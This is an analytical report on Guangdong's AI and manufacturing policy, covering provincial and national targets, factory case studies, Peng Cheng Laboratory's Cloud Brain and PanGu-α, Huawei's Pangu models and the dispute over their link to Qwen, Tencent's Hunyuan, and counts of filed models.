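The 20 billion yuan in Shenzhen Government Online's headline is money that the province's state-owned capital and enterprises have earmarked for AI projects by 2027, within a five-year programme to double their investment in manufacturing. It is company investment, not a government fund to which private manufacturers can apply. The article doesn't divide the sum between models, chips, robots and factory equipment. Three full years of benchmark grants would come to at most 240 million yuan, or about 1% of the 20 billion.

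Private firms can get other help under the plan. The province and its cities are to offer computing vouchers, and provincial funds are to support selected industrial agents. The plan also calls on the province's industrial investment funds to back AI in manufacturing, but the press accounts give no amounts.

The national pilot bases planned for Shenzhen and Dongguan would let developers test industrial models and adapt them to other systems before manufacturers use them on running production lines. A model that works on recorded data may fail when a factory connects it to old machines. Guangzhou and Shenzhen would also get "training grounds", apparently for robots, to supply training data and verify results, according to *Guangdong*.

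The plan includes a community and an "ecosystem centre" for open source, and officials are to promote industrial models built on open-source large models. This division of labour is sensible because manufacturers have fault records and other production data that model developers lack.

### The April 2026 plan

The next plan covers much more than factories. Its 63 applications still include traditional and emerging industries, and the plan increases support for the computing power, data and talent behind them, according to HKTDC. The published summaries contain no new numerical target for models or datasets.

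Some of the plan's applications would change how manufacturers work. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the plan supports faster use of AI in autonomous driving and car cabins, with Guangzhou and Shenzhen as the main centres. The plan also calls for AI tools that assist with software development, from analysing customers' needs to coding and testing. According to a news summary from April 2026, it also promotes operating systems for robots and other machines based on the open-source version of HarmonyOS, which Huawei originally developed.

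Days later, on 27 April, the province held a conference in Shenzhen to match AI suppliers with customers. Shenzhen Government Online reported that the conference presented 23 working applications, including factory inspection, from more than ten sectors. Seeing a system at work is probably more useful to a small manufacturer than reading a catalogue.

### National and city targets

China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies published the national plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), on 7 January 2026, 11 weeks after Guangdong's manufacturing plan. The national plan is much more specific about quantities than Guangdong's. Dongguan, a manufacturing city between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, later set its own numbers in 东莞市人民政府办公室's *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026).

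| | National, by 2027 | Guangdong's manufacturing plan, by 2027 | Dongguan, by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3–5 general models in deep use; industry models for every sector | "several" industry models | no number |
| Datasets | 100 in industrial fields | none reported | no number |
| Uses | 500 typical scenarios | none reported | at least 300 benchmark scenarios, in all sectors |
| Companies | 1,000 benchmark enterprises | none reported | over 70% of larger industrial firms using AI in production |

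Georgetown University published an English translation of MIIT's document that also includes a target of 1,000 industrial agents, but the target does not appear in a Chinese copy hosted by the financial news service CLS.

If Guangdong contributed in proportion to its share of manufacturing, it would supply about 12 of the 100 national datasets. Its older target of more than 50 looks ambitious by comparison, but it may include datasets from outside manufacturing, such as medicine or finance.

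The national opinions also offer a clearer method for connecting data with models. Officials are to list the data that industry models need and publish guidelines for building manufacturing datasets. Companies are to appoint chief data officers and develop their data and models together. The slogan for this approach, "Model-Data Resonance", means starting with a model's task and then collecting the data needed for it. The opinions also call for regular public rankings of large models, which would help factories choose a supplier. They encourage local governments to issue "model vouchers" as well as computing vouchers, so that firms could get help with the cost of using a model as well as training one.

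Dongguan's plan, from July 2026, covers the whole local economy. It aims for at least 800 AI-related companies and an industry worth over 100 billion yuan by 2028, rising to over 150 billion by 2030. The city supports a foundation model for manufacturing and more specialised models for tasks such as production and supply forecasting. Clothing manufacturers would get models to help choose fabrics, measure bodies and match colours. Other tools would prepare quotations and schedule orders. The city also plans to use the national pilot base to move new devices from testing to mass production.

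The 70% target is Dongguan's most informative one because it concerns use rather than the number of products on offer. But it is a goal to "strive for", and the plan does not define use. A factory with one AI camera might count the same as one whose whole schedule depends on a model. The scenario target is also loose. Dongguan's target is 300 scenarios, while the national target for manufacturing is 500, which suggests that the two governments count different things.

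### Whether factories gain from large models

Much industrial AI solves one narrow problem at a time. *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'*, an analysis of the national initiative, finds that state-owned companies and industry leaders dominate adoption and favour isolated uses, such as visual inspection, over the harder job of connecting AI to a whole production process. If that is right, a province could collect hundreds of impressive examples while ordinary suppliers with, say, 80 workers change very little.

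Guangdong's best-documented cases partly support this. 李钢, 莫谨榕 and 扶贝贝 (2026), reporters for the *Yangcheng Evening News*, toured several of the province's companies for *AI重塑广东制造图景*. At Haitian's soy sauce plant in Foshan, a system photographs each soybean and selects those of suitable colour, size and shape. The company gave no figures for any reduction in waste or improvement in the sauce.

Software at the electronics maker TCL takes under 30 seconds to plan how to load a shipping container, a job that used to take 30 minutes. The World Economic Forum gave the project an award in June 2026, which lends the case some outside support, but the published account doesn't show how many containers or how much money TCL saved. A TCL manager, Chen Zhanyuan, told the reporters that the company hopes to solve a large problem by solving many small ones. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint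 about isolated uses, because a factory can test a small system cheaply and stop if it fails.

There is also some evidence of AI being used at more stages of a company's work. Akeso, a drug maker in Zhongshan, uses it to search for new drugs, design molecules and assess whether a molecule could become a medicine. Its co-founder Li Baiyong told the *Yangcheng* reporters that both the investment and the return were very large, but gave no figure for either.

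This evidence does not settle whether factories need *large* models. The article does not describe the systems at Haitian or TCL as large models, and sorting beans or packing boxes may not need one. The steel mill in Nanjing reported better measurements than any of these Guangdong companies, but its gain came from a specialised prediction system. Large models have a more obvious advantage where the work involves manuals, drawings and questions in ordinary language, as with the shipbuilding model already in use at several Guangdong yards. That use is good evidence that engineers find the model helpful, but a manufacturer deciding whether to buy one would still want to know how many hours it saves or mistakes it prevents. The benchmark applicants had to give the industry department comparisons of this kind, and the province could easily address this doubt by publishing them.

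## Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and Tencent

Three of Guangdong's best-known AI developers are based in Shenzhen, the only city whose companies could not apply for the province's 2025 benchmark grants. Peng Cheng Laboratory is a public research institute with a very large computing system. Huawei makes AI chips and the Pangu models, and Tencent makes the Hunyuan models. The 2024 Measures name the laboratory but neither company, though provincial officials have publicly praised both.

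### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Cloud Brain

The laboratory opened in 2018, among the first in a group of research laboratories that the province set up. It appears in the 2024 Measures under computing power, not models. In measure 9, the Guangdong Provincial Government tells officials to speed up construction of public computing platforms, including Peng Cheng Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑), and to support research and development for the laboratory's "China Computing NET", which links computing centres in different cities. Measure 9 includes no sum for either, and the general promise of funding in measure 40 has no named recipient.

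Cloud Brain had a capacity of 100P in 2018 and 1,000P in 2020, and should reach 16,000P when its third stage is complete in 2026, according to 南方日报's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026). One P is a million billion calculations a second, so the finished system would have a capacity of 16 EFLOPS. That is more than a quarter of the province's 2027 target of 60 EFLOPS, if both figures use the same numerical precision. AI chips work much faster at low precision, and published totals often omit the precision.

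Cloud Brain is also the only Shenzhen project in the 2021–2025 national plan for major scientific infrastructure. The central government therefore has a large role in the project, but 南方日报 does not report its cost or how the national, provincial and city governments share it.

Outside users get 70% of the machine time on the second-stage system, which has been used to train nearly 1,000 Chinese models. China Computing NET connects more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities.

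In July 2026 the project won a first prize in China's national awards for scientific and technological progress. 南方+'s *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！* (2026) lists the laboratory's partners as Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the three state telecom operators. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) credits the project with guiding the construction of 25 computing centres across China, helping to bring Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, into mass production, and supporting more than half of China's domestic large models. The last figure is hard to interpret because "support" could mean anything from a full training run to a piece of shared software. The evidence for Cloud Brain as a machine is better, since in June 2026 its third-stage system came first in IO500, an international ranking of how fast large computers read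 and write data.

### PanGu-α, the model of 2021

The laboratory's best-documented model is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that it built with Huawei more than two years before the province's first plan for general-purpose AI. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 200 billion parameters. The team began training the largest on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips and moved half of them to other experiments partway through.

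The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw data and kept 1.1 terabytes, or about 1.4%. Roughly two-thirds of the final corpus was web pages and more than a quarter was e-books. The rest came from news, encyclopedias and public datasets.

The web pages needed the most work. Software first deleted pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese text, along with advertisements and navigation bars, and converted traditional characters to simplified ones. The first of three filters then removed any document with more than three terms from a list of 724 "sensitive words". The second detected spam, using 10,000 junk documents the team had picked out as examples, and the third scored each document's general quality. Finally, the team searched all the sources for near-duplicate documents.

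The word list was imprecise, since a serious article about a sensitive subject may use the same words as an abusive one. Converting text to simplified characters also had a drawback for a region that includes Hong Kong and Macao, where people write in traditional characters.

To choose between cleaning rules, people read random samples after each round, and the team trained a small 350-million-parameter model on 30 gigabytes of the cleaned text. If the model got better at predicting a separate set of good-quality text, the team judged the new rules to be better. This practical test is close to the National Data Administration's later definition of a high-quality dataset as one that improves a model, though someone still has to decide what belongs in the good-quality set.

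Larger versions of PanGu-α predicted text better. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next fragment of text, was 19.33 for the smallest of the three versions and 15.59 for the largest. The error was still falling when training stopped, so Zeng and colleagues considered all three under-trained. They ran their standard language tests only on the two smaller versions.

When the paper was published, the team had released its tools for spreading training across many chips as part of Huawei's MindSpore software, but was still looking for a suitable way to share the models. The laboratory later released the weights of the two smaller versions through OpenI (启智), an open-source AI community that it helps to run. In 2023 it announced PengCheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), another language model with 200 billion parameters.

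### Huawei's chips and open models

Ascend chips matter to Guangdong because American export controls restrict Chinese purchases of the best Nvidia processors, and a province that wants "independently controllable" models needs a domestic supplier. *Guangdong to further support AI firms* (Zheng, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Qu Xiaojie of the industry department named Ascend among the province's strengths. A Huawei manager said at the time that more than 80 partners had built ready-made machines for large models around Ascend, and that over 200 enterprises used them. These figures show how widely the chips are used, not how widely Pangu is used, since a customer may run another company's model on such a machine.

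At a provincial conference in February 2026, Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, promised an open AI ecosystem centred on Ascend and a platform for building industrial agents, according to *Guangdong targets 'smart' industries* (Zheng, 2026). These were company commitments and came with no provincial funding.

Huawei develops closed and open versions of Pangu. Pangu 5.5, from June 2025, was a 718-billion-parameter system for industrial customers, according to the encyclopedia article *Huawei PanGu*. Ten days after its launch, Huawei announced its first open versions, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series* reported that the weights of the larger model, Pangu Pro MoE, were available immediately. MoE, or "mixture of experts", is a design in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text, which reduces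 the computation needed to run it.

Huawei Cloud says in a press release that the open models are meant to show developers how to train and run AI efficiently on its computing power. It also continues to develop a closed version of Pangu through work with industrial customers. Offering both makes commercial sense. A free model that runs well on Ascend chips gives developers a reason to buy or rent them, while an appliance maker that wants what Huawei has learned from other manufacturers has to pay for the closed model.

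### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Days after the first open release, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group measured how much parameter values varied in certain parts of each layer, then compared the pattern across layers in the two models. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, and argued that such a pattern survives further training and so works as a fingerprint.

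Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model and that the design had important innovations of its own. It acknowledged using some open-source code from others and said it had followed the licences.

The correlation is a reason for suspicion but does not prove copying. Two models with similar designs and training methods might develop similar patterns independently, so the number means little without scores for many pairs of models known to be unrelated. Huawei's training records, including copies of the model saved early in training, would be much better evidence than either the correlation or the denial.

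Alibaba's licence for Qwen 2.5-14B allowed other companies to modify and reuse the model, so Huawei would not have acted improperly merely by building on it. The issue was whether Huawei had described its work honestly, particularly since it presented Pangu as proof that Ascend chips could train a strong model from scratch. The province's benchmark call later required applicants to state the name and country of origin of any open-source model they used, which is a sensible rule for cases like this.

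### Pangu in late 2026

On 31 July 2026 Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. ITBear's *华为开源5050亿参数盘古新模型，长上下文智能体任务再进一步* (2026) puts its training corpus at about 34 trillion tokens (fragments of text), roughly 130 times as many as in the corpus for the largest PanGu-α. Training had three stages, covering general knowledge, then reasoning and programming, then the model's behaviour and its ability to act as an agent. The model can take in about 512,000 tokens at once, enough for a large set of technical manuals.

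Huawei says it did all of this initial training on Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia processors. It released the weights, a technical report and the code for running the model, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Other companies can use these to adapt the model.

The model's quality is harder to judge. ITBear found that Huawei's report gives good results on tests of general ability, reasoning and agent tasks but doesn't compare the model with other companies' models. On complicated, realistic software work, openPangu-2.0 still trailed the leading models. If Huawei's account of the training is right, Ascend chips can support training at this scale, but that is little evidence of how good the model is. A manufacturer choosing between openPangu and another open Chinese model would have to run its own comparison.

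### Tencent

Tencent, best known for the messaging service WeChat, sells access to its Hunyuan (混元) models through its cloud business. At the April 2025 press conference, Qu also named Tencent's general-purpose models as a provincial strength. According to Zheng, Wang Jian, who manages Tencent Cloud in Guangdong, said that more than 30 industries were using its large model, including government, retail, finance and manufacturing.

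This measures the variety of uses but not their depth. One customer in each of 30 industries would make the claim true, and a shop's chatbot would count the same as a system that plans a factory's production. Wang did not say how many customers there were or report results from any of them.

Tencent has also released open models, including Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. This mixture-of-experts model has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, including nearly 1.5 trillion that other models had generated. Its licence allowed free commercial use but excluded the European Union and required very large services to seek separate permission. A factory in Foshan could use the model on these terms, so it would suit the province's planned pool of foundation models. Tencent had its own commercial reasons to release the model,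 and the 2024 Measures did not require it to.

### How many models Guangdong has

Official counts of the province's models have risen quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Models | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | filed |
| August 2024 | 63 | "released" |
| End of June 2026 | 164 | filed |
| September 2026 | 195 | filed |
| 4 December 2026 | 266 | filed |

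The 2024 figure comes from the white paper that 王 and 孙 summarised, which placed Guangdong second in China. A developer can release a model for research or for its own use without offering a service to the public, so a released model may never need filing. A filed service may also use a model that someone else released. Li Qiuling (黎, 2026) says in *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型* that the filed models include both original ones and versions that companies adapted from an existing base. If five companies adapt the same open model and file five services, the count rises by five even though nobody has trained a new foundation model.

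The number of models therefore did not necessarily quadruple between August 2024 and December 2026. The filing figures do show that public services grew from eight in 2023 to 195 in September 2026. By then Guangdong had nearly a fifth of the national total, according to 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026).

The latest increase, from 195 to 266, is unusually large. The earlier rise from 164 to 195 matches the 31 companies that received certificates in October. Another 35 models received certificates on 4 December, which would bring the total to 230, but 邹 reported 266. Officials may have approved another 36 without a ceremony, or they may have broadened what they count.

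Filing figures are also a poor guide to where the largest developers are. Li reported that 94 of the 164 models filed by the end of June were in Guangzhou, but Huawei, Tencent and Peng Cheng Laboratory are all in Shenzhen. Guangzhou has many companies that make services for schools, hospitals and offices, and each can add a filing without training a model on the scale of Pangu.

More than 90% of the 195 models in the September count were for specific industries, leaving fewer than 20 for general use. This suits the province's preference for practical applications, but "industry" covers much more than manufacturing, so the filing total is a poor guide to how many models are used in factories. 南都大数据研究院 describes one model that helps online exporters with tax refunds, another that turns building occupants' requests into work orders, and a third that generates calming music in response to brain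 signals. The July group included several for emotional companionship and mental health.

### Help with filing

The joint laboratory for generative AI safety, which opened on 15 September 2025, is the province's most practical service for these smaller developers. Its locally hosted testing system has about a million test items. Companies can check their own models on it before they apply, and it is also used for verification during filing and inspections afterwards, according to 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026). The laboratory also rates models on fairness, reliability and robustness, which is whether they still work properly when conditions change or someone tries to mislead them.

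A small company without safety specialists can therefore find problems before a regulator does. The head of technology governance at the robot maker UBTech told 南都大数据研究院 that Guangdong had turned filing from a regulatory procedure into a public service. Filings accelerated after the laboratory opened, but demand for AI services was also growing, and there are no published figures for how much time or money the laboratory saves applicants.

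Companies practise on the same system that inspectors use, so if they see the inspection questions in advance, they can train a model to pass them without making it safer in general. Having a million items makes memorisation harder, and the laboratory could reduce the risk further by keeping some secret and replacing them regularly. The laboratory's plan for 2026–2028 adds safety tests for agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they take actions as well as answer questions.

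### Who gets provincial money

No published plan links a sum of provincial money to PanGu-α, Huawei's later Pangu models or Hunyuan. The closest the plans come to direct support is the order to speed up Cloud Brain, computing infrastructure that many developers share. The three developers may have received research grants or tax relief under other programmes, but that would not show that the AI plans funded their models.

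The benchmark grants will probably do little to change this. They exclude Shenzhen, where all three organizations have their headquarters, although a Huawei or Tencent subsidiary registered elsewhere in Guangdong might qualify for one project. Smaller developers in Guangzhou, Foshan or Dongguan have a better chance of a grant for an industry model.

The eight industry models on the April 2025 list received publicity but no prize money. Most of the 266 filed models are less closely connected to the plans. Their developers are in Guangdong, and some had help with the filing paperwork.
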